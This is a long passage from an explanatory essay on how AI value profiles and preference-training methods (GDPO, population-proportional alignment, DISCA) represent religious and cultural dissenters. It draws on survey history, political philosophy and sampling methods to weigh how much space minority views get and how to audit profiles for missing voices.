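DPO did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning, as expected from the two formulas above, and GDPO did best. The ranking was the same for the smaller model. In one example, the model trained with GDPO generated text calling the European Union's climate policy a very bad job, a view 8% of respondents held.

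The model's replies must also express the beliefs it picks. GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained the chosen belief, and for GDPO's version of Pythia, only 57% to 59% did. A model could therefore pick the dissenting belief in the right proportion and still write something else in many of its replies. Both models were tiny by today's standards. A modern one would probably express its chosen belief more reliably, but someone would have to test that.

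GDPO also requires a label for each belief. If the example community's developer had answers to a follow-up question about reasons, they could split "yes" into a reformers' belief with a 10% share and a critics' belief with a 5% share.

### Giving each answer its share without labels

Developers often have only comparisons between answers and no record of who holds which view. Kim and colleagues developed population-proportional alignment for this situation. For each answer, the method looks at the comparisons with every other answer and takes the lowest share of people who prefer it. This share is an upper limit on how many people rank the answer first, because anyone who ranks it first would prefer it in every comparison. The method then gives each answer a probability proportional to its upper limit.

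With two answers, the result is exact, so the example community's model would choose A 85% of the time and B 15%. With three answers, the outcome depends on people's second choices. Suppose those who side with custom prefer an argument from scripture to one from equal rights, while the reformers and the critics each prefer the other's argument to the customary rule.

| Answer | Share who rank it first | Share in its worst comparison | Probability in the model |
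|---|---|---|---|
| Only men may lead | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| Women may lead because scripture allows it | 10% | 15% | 14% |
| Women may lead because people have equal rights | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The reformers keep their own answer, and even gain a little, without anyone having to identify them. This works only if the raters saw their answer.

Kim and colleagues also proved that you can't always tell from comparisons alone how many people rank each answer first. With M possible answers, no method that relies on comparisons can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its supporters' share, which is a fifth of that share when there are ten answers.

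The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and scoring how well it treated the worst-served answer, as a fraction of that answer's support. In an invented survey about favourite colours with ten options, the new method scored 0.088 and DPO scored 0.000. On more realistic requests, where a model made the comparisons on behalf of groups with different tastes, the new method scored 0.143 against DPO's 0.132 for preferences about expertise, and 0.501 against 0.379 for style. The improvement on expertise is small, although the researchers note that they had to estimate these scores from another model's noisy classifications.

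Proportional answers also win fewer comparisons. In the colour survey, people preferred the proportional model's answer to the original model's 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO. This is partly unavoidable. If the example community's model always chose A, 85% of members would agree with its answer, but if it chose A 85% of the time and B 15%, an average of only 74.5% would (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). A developer who picks the model that wins the most comparisons will therefore tend to pick one that never gives the minority's answer. Kim and colleagues added a setting that gradually shifts the model from proportional answers to the majority's choice, so developers can at least make this trade-off deliberately.

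### Treating disagreement as a warning

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCA, a method that uses disagreement within a country as a signal while a model is answering. Without changing the model's weights, DISCA asks it the same question under four descriptions based on World Values Survey data. Three describe the country's young, middle-aged and older people, and the fourth describes the country as a whole. DISCA then measures how strongly the model favours one option over the other under each description.

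The main direction of the correction comes from the average of the four. DISCA then searches nearby for an adjustment that avoids a large loss for any of the four, weighting losses more heavily than equal gains. It runs the search twice and keeps less of the adjustment the more the two results differ, which tends to happen when the four descriptions disagree. Finally, it pulls each answer towards the average of its earlier answers for the same country.

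Dao-Sy and colleagues tested DISCA on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, using judgments from people in 20 countries. DISCA reduced the distance between the models' preferences and people's by 10% to 24% for six of the seven models and by 3% for the smallest. That is a useful gain for a method that needs no training, but most of it came from the four descriptions and the running average. When the researchers removed the adjustment that responds to disagreement, the average error fell slightly for all seven models.

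The method also represents dissenters less well than its use of disagreement suggests. The four voices are prompts to one model, and three of them differ only by age group. If the example community's reformers were spread evenly across the generations, all four voices would probably answer "no", and DISCA would detect no disagreement. Its theory treats each voice as a noisy estimate of one national preference, so it interprets disagreement as uncertainty about the answer rather than as part of it.

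Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge these limits. By DISCA's own calculations, at least one of the four voices lost out in more than half of the dilemmas they checked. Simply averaging the four sets of probabilities also matched the target better than DISCA did when the target was a whole distribution over several options and the researchers switched off the running average. They warn that such a tool could entrench a harmful majority view. They suggest that a system should treat strong disagreement among the voices as a reason to abstain or refer the decision to someone else, which may be the most useful part of the proposal for a disputed religious question.

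### What one user sees

Over many replies, GDPO and population-proportional alignment can both bring a model's answers closer to a community's distribution, but each user still receives one reply at a time. Suppose all million members of the example community ask who may lead worship, and the model matches the community's distribution perfectly. It would give answer B 150,000 times, but 127,500 of those replies would go to people who side with custom and 22,500 to dissenters. If two members compared their replies, the replies would conflict about a quarter of the time, but nothing in either one would show that the community was divided.

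A researcher simulating a survey wants this kind of variation because she will collect thousands of answers and count them. Someone asking a chatbot about her own community would be better off with a single reply that describes the disagreement and attributes each view to the members who hold it. Every user would get such a reply, regardless of chance or the model's randomness setting.

A developer could train a model to answer this way with ordinary DPO if the raters see such replies and prefer them. The magnification would then favour the dissenters. If 60% of the raters preferred a reply that mentions the disagreement to a flat "no", then under the formula, with even starting odds and a β of 0.1, the model would mention it in about 98% of its replies. If 60% preferred the flat "no", that share would fall below 2%.

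## Deciding how much weight reformers should have

When a reply describes a community's disagreement, the developer still has to decide how much space to give each side. Reformers are 10% of the example community, and a developer could give them a tenth of the reply, half of it, or none. People who favour giving reformers a generous share often argue that many views nearly everyone now holds once belonged to a small minority, and that a profile made at the time might have left them out. Long-running surveys make it possible to check this argument.

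### Two minorities that became majorities

In 1958, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and White people. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) puts approval at 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide, and at 94% in 2021. More people disapproved than approved until 1983, according to Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages*, and approval did not pass 50% until 1997.

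British opinion of homosexuality changed almost as much. The World Values Survey asks how justifiable it is, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) counts answers from 8 to 10 as "justifiable", and their share rose from 12% in 1981 to 66% in 2022. Our World in Data's *Homophobic attitudes have fallen in Western Europe and the United States* counts answers from 1 to 4, whose share fell from 61% in 1984 to 15% in 2022.

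| Type of profile | US, 1968 | US, 2021 | Britain, early 1980s | Britain, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | Disapprove | Approve | 1 to 4 | 8 to 10 |
| Average | 0.20 out of 1 | 0.94 out of 1 | 2.9 to 5.5 out of 10 | 6.4 to 8.5 out of 10 |
| Distributional | 20% approve | 94% approve | 61% at 1–4, 27% at 5–7, 12% at 8–10 | 15% at 1–4, 19% at 5–7, 66% at 8–10 |

(The British modes are the most common of the three ranges. The averages are limits, calculated by putting everyone at the bottom or the top of their range. The early figures combine 1981 with 1984, so they are approximate.)

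The modal profile fails the test in both countries because it would not have shown the view that later prevailed. The average does better in the United States, but only because the question there had two answers, so the average equals the share who approve. On Britain's ten-point scale, the average would have hidden the minority.

The distribution passes if the sample is large enough. A survey of 1,200 Americans in 1958 would have included about 48 who approved of interracial marriage, but a random sample of 20, the number per country that Zhang and colleagues used for fine-tuning, would have had a 44% chance of including none. A modal profile with separate entries by race would also have recorded the view early, since 56% of non-White adults already approved in 1968, compared with 17% of White adults. This disagreement followed demographic lines, but many disputes within a religion do not.

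Even the distribution for 1968 wouldn't have shown people's reasons or where opinion was heading. In 2024, 20% of Americans favoured a ban on handguns, according to Gallup, the same share that approved of interracial marriage in 1968. But Gallup's *Record-Low 26% in U.S. Favor Handgun Ban* (2011) reports that support for a handgun ban had fallen from 60% in 1959. A profile that included earlier results would at least distinguish a growing minority from one that used to be a majority.

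### Minorities that stayed minorities

In both examples above, the reformers' views later prevailed. The British survey also asked about other conduct, and some views held by a minority in 1981 fared very differently from others in the years that followed.

| Share of Britons who called it justifiable | 1981 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 20% | 47% |
| Divorce | 18% | 64% |
| Abortion | 14% | 48% |
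| Homosexuality | 12% | 66% |
| Prostitution | 7% | 17% |
| Cheating on taxes | 7% | 1% |

The size of a minority in 1981 was a poor guide to its size in 2022. In 1981, many more people supported euthanasia than accepted homosexuality, but by 2022 the reverse was true. About as many people accepted prostitution as tax cheating in 1981, but by 2022 acceptance of prostitution had more than doubled and acceptance of tax cheating had nearly vanished.

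The campaign to bring back Prohibition is a fairer comparison than tax cheats, who weren't really a reform movement. The United States banned the sale of alcohol nationally from 1920 to 1933, and many of the ban's supporters argued from their Protestant faith. In 1945, Gallup found that 32% of Americans would vote to make the country "dry" again and 61% would vote to keep it "wet". As a share of the public, the dry minority was eight times the size of the minority that approved of interracial marriage in 1958. Its members wanted to change a prevailing norm, often for reasons their neighbours also respected, but they never got national Prohibition back.

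Assuming that every minority's views will eventually prevail is a hindsight error. People remember the reformers whose views later generations came to share, and compare today's dissenters only with them. The error also tends to favour reformers who want a community to become less strict. People who want it to become stricter are reformers too, but most developers would probably not include campaigners for Prohibition, for example, among the voices to protect.

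A builder who always assumed that a community would move towards its more liberal side would have done fairly well since about 1999. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) traced 40 countries through three or four waves of the World Values Survey and found that nearly all ended up more secular and more inclined towards self-expression than they began. But only ten countries moved clearly in one direction, while six, including India, Japan and Jordan, sharply reversed direction. Four barely moved, and the data were insufficient to determine the paths of the other twenty.

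One country's history is also weak evidence about another's. Overcoming Bias' *World Value Drift* quotes an analysis of 76 countries in which variation between countries in views on homosexuality grew by 141% between 1981 and 2022. Western countries became more accepting of individual freedom on such questions, while views in Asia and Africa stayed roughly stable. In the comparison by King's College London, 2% of Nigerians called homosexuality justifiable. That share may rise as Britain's did from 12% in 1981, or it may stay at 2% for decades, and no one can tell which from the British figures.

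### How old the answers are

Profiles also misjudge reformers when they go out of date. The share of Britons who called casual sex justifiable rose from 27% in 2018 to 42% in 2022. Views like these can change within a generation, as well as when younger people replace older ones. Among the pre-war generation, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 7% in 1981 to 44% in 2022, so even a profile that kept a separate record for each person would have needed new interviews.

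Most national profiles for AI still rely on the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Its interviews took place in 2017 in the United States and Russia, 2018 in Egypt and China, 2020 in Iran and 2022 in the United Kingdom. The European Values Study, a partner programme, reports that the wave's final update, in April 2024, added interviews from India in 2023. A developer who trains a model on the American answers in December 2026 is therefore using opinions that are about nine years old.

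Newer answers exist but don't seem to be public. Canada and Thailand were the first countries in the eighth wave, according to the World Values Survey (2025), which promised the researchers who run the survey early access to every country's data. The survey's news list in May 2026 included no public release. In July, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* still described the 2017–2022 wave as the most recent, and in October *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) still counted seven waves. More data is coming from Europe, where fieldwork for the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began in December 2025. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, announces a £1 million grant for a British survey in 2026.

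A developer can't fill the gap by asking a model what people think now. Daryani and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus estimate how each country would answer the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. The models placed countries fairly close to their latest surveyed positions, but the survey wave that best matched each estimate was on average 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude) older than the country's latest survey. Naming the year in the prompt made almost no difference. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced 45% to 68% of the movement.

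The lag is probably somewhat exaggerated. No survey exists after the latest one, so a model that places a country wrongly can appear late or on time but never early. This problem doesn't affect the shortfall in movement, which is more worrying for reformers who are gaining support. A model that underestimates how far a country has moved will tend to underestimate these reformers too, although national averages can't show by how much.

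Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, also found that models fit the latest wave best, and they explicitly assume that models should reflect contemporary opinion. That aim is sensible when describing what people believe. An accurate profile of Americans in 1968 would have reported that only 20% approved of interracial marriage, and the injustice of the majority's view would not have justified changing the number. But a survey can't settle whether a model at that time should have advised a couple according to the majority's view, because that is a moral question.

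### Who may speak for a tradition

Political philosophers have argued for decades about how to treat people who disagree with their own communities. They wrote about courts, governments and critics, not AI, but their disagreements apply directly to how a profile should treat reformers.

Michael Walzer argues that criticism gets its force from meanings the critic shares with the people criticised. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, he compares two biblical prophets. Jonah is a stranger in Nineveh and can warn its people only in the most general terms that their wickedness will destroy them. Amos reminds his fellow Israelites of their escape from slavery and their covenant with God, and then accuses the rich of selling the poor "for a pair of shoes". He can say much more than Jonah because his listeners already accept the standards he holds them to.

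Walzer also expected people to dispute shared meanings. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he writes that when they do, a just society must be "faithful to the disagreements" and provide ways to express them. This is a good argument for recording a reformer's reasons in her community's own terms, but a weaker one for counting her more than once, because a critic of this kind succeeds by persuading the other members.

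Susan Moller Okin doubted that such meanings are really shared. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), she objected that the powerful have usually had the most influence over a society's understandings, so appealing to those understandings can end up endorsing domination. A survey can't easily answer this objection, because women who oppose women's ordination would give the same response whether they hold that view on reflection or because everyone they trusted taught it to them.

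Uma Narayan and Seyla Benhabib argue against the idea that a culture is a uniform whole. Narayan calls this idea the "package picture", in which each culture is separate from the others and has fixed contents. In *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), she answers the charge that Indian feminists like her are just Westernised. She traces her feminism to her mother's unhappiness at home, which she noticed long before she had a theory to explain it. She also shows that people use the charge selectively, since Hindu nationalists who dismissed feminism as a foreign import were happy to spread their own message by television.

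Benhabib argues in *The Claims of Culture* (2002) that observers, with help from local elites, impose most of the unity they see in a culture, while people inside it know it as a set of competing stories. Someone building a value profile is such an observer. If she asks a community's recognised leaders to check which answers sound authentic, she gives them the power that Narayan describes, and they may well remove the reformers' argument as foreign. Benhabib also insists that nobody should be assigned to a cultural group automatically by birth. A model that guesses a user's opinions from her religion or country does something close to this.

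### Protection, exit and dissent

Okin's best-known essay, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), is about what happens when a state accommodates a minority's customs. In the 1980s, the French government quietly accommodated immigrant men by allowing them to bring more than one wife into the country. When reporters eventually interviewed the wives, the women said that polygamy had been barely tolerable in their countries of origin and was unbearable in France. Okin concluded that women must take part in any negotiation over group rights, especially young women, because older women often help enforce the existing rules.

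Azizah al-Hibri, a Muslim legal scholar, replied that Okin wrote as an outsider and overlooked the support for women's equality within Islam. A developer could make the mistake she describes by protecting women from a tradition while ignoring the women who argue for equality from within it. Okin's remedy also requires more than adding women to a sample, as Pew's figures on Mormon women and ordination showed.

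Other writers on "minorities within minorities" have described the same danger in law. Leslie Green warned that a society that respects groups but not their internal dissenters risks becoming a "mosaic of tyrannies". Ayelet Shachar, in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), discusses the case of Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico. The tribe admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not those of women who did. In 1978 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, largely out of respect for tribal self-government. The United States' treatment of Native Americans gives strong reasons for that respect, but the decision left Martinez's children without membership in the community where they had grown up.

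In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), Chandran Kukathas accepts that groups are divided and that their leaders' interests often differ from those of ordinary members. He opposes special rights for groups because they would entrench whoever is in charge, but he also opposes outside interference in how groups live. In his view, a community's authority rests on its members' willingness to stay, and their essential protection is the freedom to leave for a wider society that will take them in. Okin replied in 2002 that this freedom is least realistic for those who need it most, such as girls with little education who marry early.

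Leaving also creates a problem for profiles, because a community looks more united once its critics have gone. Kukathas could fairly answer that the remaining members really are more united. His view suggests that a model should let users choose or refuse a community's profile without changing its contents.

Madhavi Sunder thinks that people shouldn't have to choose between their culture and their freedom within it. In *Cultural Dissent* (2001), she criticises courts for treating an association's leaders as the authority on what it stands for. One of her targets is the Supreme Court's decision in 2000 that the Boy Scouts could exclude James Dale, a gay assistant scoutmaster, because his presence would interfere with the organisation's message. Scouts disagreed about that message, and by accepting the leaders' version the court helped them to win an internal argument. (The Scouts ended their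 ban on gay adult leaders in 2015.)

Sunder's argument suits a profile better than the other arguments because it doesn't depend on the dissenters being right, numerous or likely to win. Dissenters are members of the community, so an account of what members think is incomplete without them. A developer who records only the official position takes a side, much as Sunder thinks the court did.

### The case against extra weight

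None of this shows that reformers should get more weight than their share of the community. If someone asks what the example community thinks about women leading worship, the accurate answer is that 70% oppose it. A model that gave the reformers' view first and at greatest length would mislead a journalist, a new neighbour or a woman deciding whether to join. It would also mislead the reformers, who need to know how many people they still have to persuade.

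Giving reformers extra weight would also let outsiders choose a tradition's direction, because somebody has to decide which dissenters deserve it, and that person usually works for an AI company. The models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested already leaned towards secular and self-expression values, so the people and programs making the selection would favour reformers who share those values. A member who wanted women to worship in a separate building would be just as much a reformer, but she would be unlikely to get the extra weight.

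The legal scholar David Schraub has examined how outsiders can use dissenting members against their own group. His term "dissident minority" is narrower than the usual "internal dissenter". It means a member of a marginalised group who rejects a position that the group considers vital to its survival or equality, such as a Black conservative or an anti-Zionist Jew. Such people face unusual hostility, including accusations of treason from other members. They can also gain influence far beyond their numbers, because outsiders value group members who agree with them.

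Schraub writes that in 1942 the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing was considering whether to end segregated seating in its cafeteria. Most of its Black employees wanted segregation to end, but some older ones did not, and the managers chose those older workers to represent the rest. The plan failed because they reported what the majority wanted, and the bureau eventually desegregated.

He concludes that dissidents may argue for their views in public as freely as anyone else, since a group's consensus can be wrong even about its own oppression. But neither they nor their allies may offer their agreement as a substitute for listening to the group. A model could easily break this narrow rule. A user who wants to hear that a religious minority supports some policy could ask for "a member's view", receive a dissident's, and never learn that most members disagree.

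His argument applies most clearly when the community is marginalised and the dissenters agree with powerful outsiders. It is weaker when the community's leaders hold power over the dissenters, as in the disputes that concern Okin. Many communities are both vulnerable to the wider society and powerful over their own members. People building a profile can respect both concerns by including the dissenters and stating how many there are.

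Extra weight could also harm the reformers. Opponents already accuse people like Narayan of importing foreign ideas. If a foreign company's chatbot visibly favoured the reformers, that accusation would be easier to believe, and arguments based on shared scripture would be less persuasive to their intended audience.

### Three rules for the example community

Suppose a model has 200 words to describe what the example community thinks about women leading worship. The developer could divide the words by each position's share of members. She could guarantee every position 25 words and divide the remaining 100 by share. Or she could count each reformer as three people. The table shows how many words each position would get.

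| Rule | No | Unsure | Reformers | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by share | 140 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Guaranteed mention | 95 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Threefold weight for reformers | 117 | 25 | 50 | 8 |

Weighting views by the share of people who hold them is the right rule when a profile is meant to describe a community, because it preserves the proportions. This applies to survey simulations, answer keys and any statement of how many people hold a view. The rule is a poor way to divide up a reply, since a minority view might get only ten words, and nobody can explain a rejection of scriptural authority in that few.

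A guaranteed mention doesn't inflate anyone's support, because the model's output would still include the figures: 70% say no and 10% are reformers. It takes more space from the majority than threefold weight does, which may seem unfair to them, but the extra space is used for explanation. A guaranteed mention suits a chatbot that informs or advises people, including members who are undecided. It also comes closest to what Walzer, Benhabib and Sunder ask for, and it is consistent with Schraub's warning as long as the shares appear next to the arguments.

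It is difficult to decide who qualifies for a mention. A minimum share of 5% would have excluded the Americans who approved of interracial marriage in 1958, while a minimum of 2% might admit more positions than a short reply can hold. One solution is to apply the minimum to each answer, then describe the main reasons people give for it. With a 12% minimum, this would include both the reformers and the critics in the example community, while applying the minimum to each group separately would exclude them. Any minimum has to apply equally to people who want stricter rules.

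Giving reformers three times the weight increases their apparent support as well as the space they get. Their share rises from 10% to 3 × 0.10 / (1 + 2 × 0.10), or 25%, and the share who say no falls to 58%. Applying the same multiplier to the historical minorities shows how much the results depend on luck.

| Minority view | Actual share | With threefold weight | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
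| Approve of interracial marriage, US, 1968 | 20% | 43% | 94% in 2021 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable, Britain, 1981 | 12% | 29% | 66% in 2022 |
| Make the country "dry", US, 1945 | 32% | 59% | National Prohibition never returned |
| Cheating on taxes is justifiable, Britain, 1981 | 7% | 18% | 1% in 2022 |

The rule would have turned only one minority into a majority, the one that wanted Prohibition back. The two that eventually prevailed would have remained minorities, so the rule would have done badly even at predicting the future. A builder could try to exclude Prohibitionists and tax cheats, but only by judging which minorities deserved to win, and then her judgment, rather than the multiplier, would decide which views gained influence.

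In preference training, a developer who raised reformers' weight to give them a modest boost would also see almost no effect at first and then a sudden reversal. With even starting odds and a β of 0.1, the earlier formula for direct preference optimization gives a probability of about 3 in 100 million to the answer that women may lead worship. Counting each reformer three times raises this only to about 1 in 7,000. Counting each one seven times raises it to 22%, and nine times to 75%.

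Giving reformers extra attention can still be useful. A researcher can interview more of them than their numbers justify to learn their reasons, then reduce their weight when she calculates shares. She can also count dissenters more heavily without favouring them if she is correcting for their low response rate, but she rarely knows that rate.

Giving reformers extra weight is easiest to defend when the community chooses to do it, for instance to include people whom the present rule excludes in a discussion of the community's future. The developer should then publish the multiplier so that others can undo the weighting. If *s* is the reformers' weighted share and *k* the multiplier, their actual share is *s* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*s*). For the example community, that is 0.25 / (3 − 2 × 0.25), or 10%.

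## Checking a profile for missing voices and repairing it

Anyone who knows a developer's multiplier can undo her weighting, but no calculation can recover a view that the profile never contained. Finding such views takes an audit, and there are few examples to follow. Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that would put one contested question to several well-sampled groups, collect the positions people take and record which of them each group considers relevant or defensible. This would show that a position is missing from a model's answers, but to repair the profile, a developer also needs to know where the position was lost.

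An auditor could find out in four steps:

1. List the community's internal disputes from sources independent of the profile.
2. Follow each position through the making of the profile and record how many people still represent it at each stage.
3. Question the finished model to see whether it reports that the dispute exists, roughly how common each side is, and the dissenters' reasons in their own terms.
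4. Ask members on each side whether they recognise their own position in the model's answers.

### Listing the disputes

Good sources include the community's own press, scholarship about it, court and disciplinary records, and the publications of reform movements. For the dispute over ordaining Mormon women, an auditor could start with Ordain Women's website, The Salt Lake Tribune and the reports of Kate Kelly's excommunication. She should list who holds each position and the reasons they give, and note the dates of her oldest and newest sources. She should finish this list before reading the profile, or she will tend to look for positions it already includes.

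Someone checking a profile for missing voices can't look for a view she has never heard of. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, when they held workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawaii to design tools for checking AI answers about Hawaiian culture. Participants wanted to see which perspectives an answer leaves out, but the most practical design checks only for perspectives the user names, so she must already know what ought to be there. Reading one community newspaper isn't enough to learn this. Some participants said that even Hawaiian-language newspapers took different editorial lines depending on who was in charge.

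Ordinary conversation is another source. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that extracts opinions from natural crowd discussions, sorts them into clusters and checks which clusters a model's answers express. An auditor could sort opinions from a community's forums in the same way and check which clusters the profile includes. The people who write there may not be typical of the community, but at this stage the auditor only needs to learn that a position exists.

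Two auditors who work separately can also estimate how many disputes they have missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one finds 12 disputes in the example community and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The second auditor found two thirds of the first one's disputes. If she found two thirds of all disputes, there are about 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is missing. This estimate is probably too low, because both auditors will easily find the loud disputes and may both miss the quiet ones.

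### Following a position through the stages

For women leading worship, the losses in the example community add up as follows.

| Stage | Reformers | Critics | All dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in 1,200 interviews | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Interviewed | 65 | 32 | 97 |
| Recorded as saying yes | 43 | 22 | 65 |
| Present in a modal profile | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These invented figures are based on the assumptions that dissenters respond at half the usual rate, that a third of the dissenters interviewed say "no" to protect themselves, and that reformers and critics do so equally often. By the third row, 36% of the expected dissenters remain, and a distribution would show them as 5.4% of the community.

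Better interviewing alone would still leave the modal profile with no dissenters, because "no" would be the most common answer even if all 180 had taken part and answered truthfully. Switching to a distribution without better interviewing would still put dissent at about a third of its true level, so the builder has to do both.

An auditor of a real community doesn't know how many dissenters there are, so she can't fill in the first row and has to work backwards from the 65. If she thinks dissenters respond at 0.5 to 1.5 times the usual rate and up to a third of them hide their view, their true share could be anywhere from 3.7% to 15%. A large list experiment could narrow that range.

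Other losses are easier to confirm if the developer kept records. The auditor can check whether the survey asked about the dispute, whether someone deleted the "don't know" answers, and whether a moderator removed "Our scriptures allow women to lead worship" as a duplicate. She can also check whether any of the answers that raters saw made the reformers' argument.

### Questioning the model

The auditor should start with a question that an ordinary user might ask, such as "May women lead worship in this community?" Asking what the reformers think would reveal that there are reformers. She should repeat the question many times in different words. If none of 100 replies mentions a dispute, she can be about 95% confident that the model mentions one in fewer than 3% of replies. She should ask directly about the size of each side and its reasons only after this step.

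A model might state correctly that 15% of members favour women leading worship and still answer "no" every time it speaks as a member. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the percentages a model reports, the answers sampled from it and the probabilities it gives to the options are different measures, so the auditor should record which she used. With sampled answers, the majority choice rate and the number of different options the model chose will show whether it has settled on a single answer.

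To score a reply that describes several positions, Wu and Bodhwani suggest two measures:

coverage = positions on both lists / positions on the auditor's list

validity = positions on both lists / positions in the reply

Suppose the auditor's list has three positions: the customary rule that only men may lead, the reformers' view that scripture allows women to lead, and the view that women may lead because people have equal rights. The model's reply gives the customary rule, the argument from equal rights, and a claim that most members no longer care. Coverage and validity are both two thirds, and the reformers' position is missing. Validity matters because a model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, including some that nobody in the community holds.

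Matching has to be strict, because a reply can mention women, worship and scripture without containing the reformers' argument. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared human and AI-written book reviews and found that models covered the subjects people raised considerably better than the perspectives people took on them. Giving the model a file of members' opinions to summarise may not solve this. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that every model tested represented minority opinions less well than the rest when summarising 1,000 opinions on each of two public questions.

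### Asking members whether they recognise themselves

An auditor may be satisfied with a description that reformers would consider a caricature, so community members should judge it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a method the auditor could adapt. In the study, 1,208 Americans each wrote their views on three questions, then rated how far answers from eight models represented those views, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Participants also voted on one another's statements, and software grouped people who had voted alike. An answer counted as covering a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4.

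On average, each of the eight models covered 39% of the views, and only 69% of the views were covered by at least one model. The method is more useful than the scores because the models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now out of date.

Two changes would make the method suit internal dissent. Grouping people by their votes could put reformers with the majority, as it could on Polis, so the auditor should group them by the reasons they give. The auditor should also use the version of the score that counts every view equally. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also offer a version that weights each view by its popularity, but it would give 85% to a reply that satisfied only the example community's opponents and unsure members.

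She needs a fair number of judges. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average from 20 reformers has a margin of error of about 0.4, too wide to tell a 4.2 from a 3.8. With 100 reformers, the margin is 0.2.

It would be cheaper to have a model play the members. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that an automated judge ranked the eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but the judge had seen each participant's written view and their ratings of other answers. Without that information, simulated people can be very inaccurate. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models answered survey questions as 640 invented citizens, and their answers differed from the real population's by 23 to 31 percentage points. The newer GPT-6-sol was no closer than GPT-4.1-mini. A developer can use an automated judge to help compare drafts between audits, but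 only real members can say whether they recognise themselves in the profile.

### Interviewing more of a small group

If the audit finds too few dissenters, the most familiar repair is oversampling. Surveyors interview more members of a group than its share of the population would call for, then count each of those interviews for less. In *Appendix A*, Sahgal, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe how Pew did this in India. Between November 2019 and March 2020, interviewers spoke to 29,999 adults in 17 languages. The researchers wanted extra interviews with Muslims, Christians, Sikhs, Buddhists, Jains and people in the Northeast. Pew's 2025 survey left out much of that region.

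They used the 2011 census to give areas with many members of religious minorities a higher chance of selection. Mansahi and Sameli, two subdistricts in Bihar, each had about 84,000 people, but Mansahi was 44% Muslim and Sameli 9%, so Mansahi was more likely to be selected. The final sample included 1,782 Sikhs, 1,011 Christians and 719 Buddhists, and weighting restored each group's proper share in the national results.

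The method has limits even with a good census. The survey still fell short of its targets for Muslims and Jains, and reached only 109 Jains. Interviewers couldn't enter the Kashmir Valley, so the researchers moved 480 planned interviews to other Muslim-majority areas, whose residents may well disagree with Kashmiris.

Oversampling makes figures for the whole community less precise. In the example community, suppose half the reformers live in university districts that contain a fifth of the members. Reformers are then 25% of the people in those districts and 6.25% elsewhere. If everyone responds, a random sample of 1,200 would include about 120 reformers, while 600 interviews in the university districts and 600 elsewhere would include about 188. To restore the true shares, the researcher counts each person in the university districts as 0.4 people and everyone else as 1.6, which brings the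 reformers back to 10%. Her figures for the whole community are then only about as precise as those from a random sample of 882.

No census shows where reformers live, so she would first have to find them with a screening question. Surveyors can select people by how they practise a religion, as Pew Research Center has done by oversampling monthly churchgoers among Catholics, Black Protestants and two groups of White Protestants. But a screening question about women leading worship will miss everyone who is afraid to answer truthfully, so oversampling would produce more interviews with the reformers who are least afraid.

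### Reaching hidden groups through their members

In chain-referral sampling, members of a hidden group recruit one another, so researchers don't need a list of members. *Evaluation of the role of location and distance in recruitment* describes a stricter form, respondent-driven sampling, in which researchers choose a few people as "seeds" and give each one coupons, usually three, to pass on to others in the group. Recruits receive coupons in turn, and people earn a reward for taking part and for recruiting. People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers usually give them less weight.

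The 2020 survey of religion in Iran used a looser version of this approach. Maleki and Tamimi Arab started the survey in many separate online networks, including those of ethnic and religious minorities and regime supporters, and let people pass it on for 16 days. Fewer than 10% of respondents had taken part in GAMAAN's earlier surveys, which suggests that it reached well beyond the researchers' usual followers. But women were only 32% of the respondents the researchers kept, compared with 47% of the target population. Weighting to correct this and other imbalances reduced the effective sample size from 39,981 to about 1,911.

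In *Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling*, McCreesh, Frost and colleagues tested the stricter form in rural Uganda on a group about which they already had full information, 2,402 male heads of household. The 927 men they recruited were broadly representative, but too few were younger or better-off, and the usual statistical corrections failed to reduce the bias. These men were well connected and had no reason to hide, so the method would probably do worse among frightened reformers.

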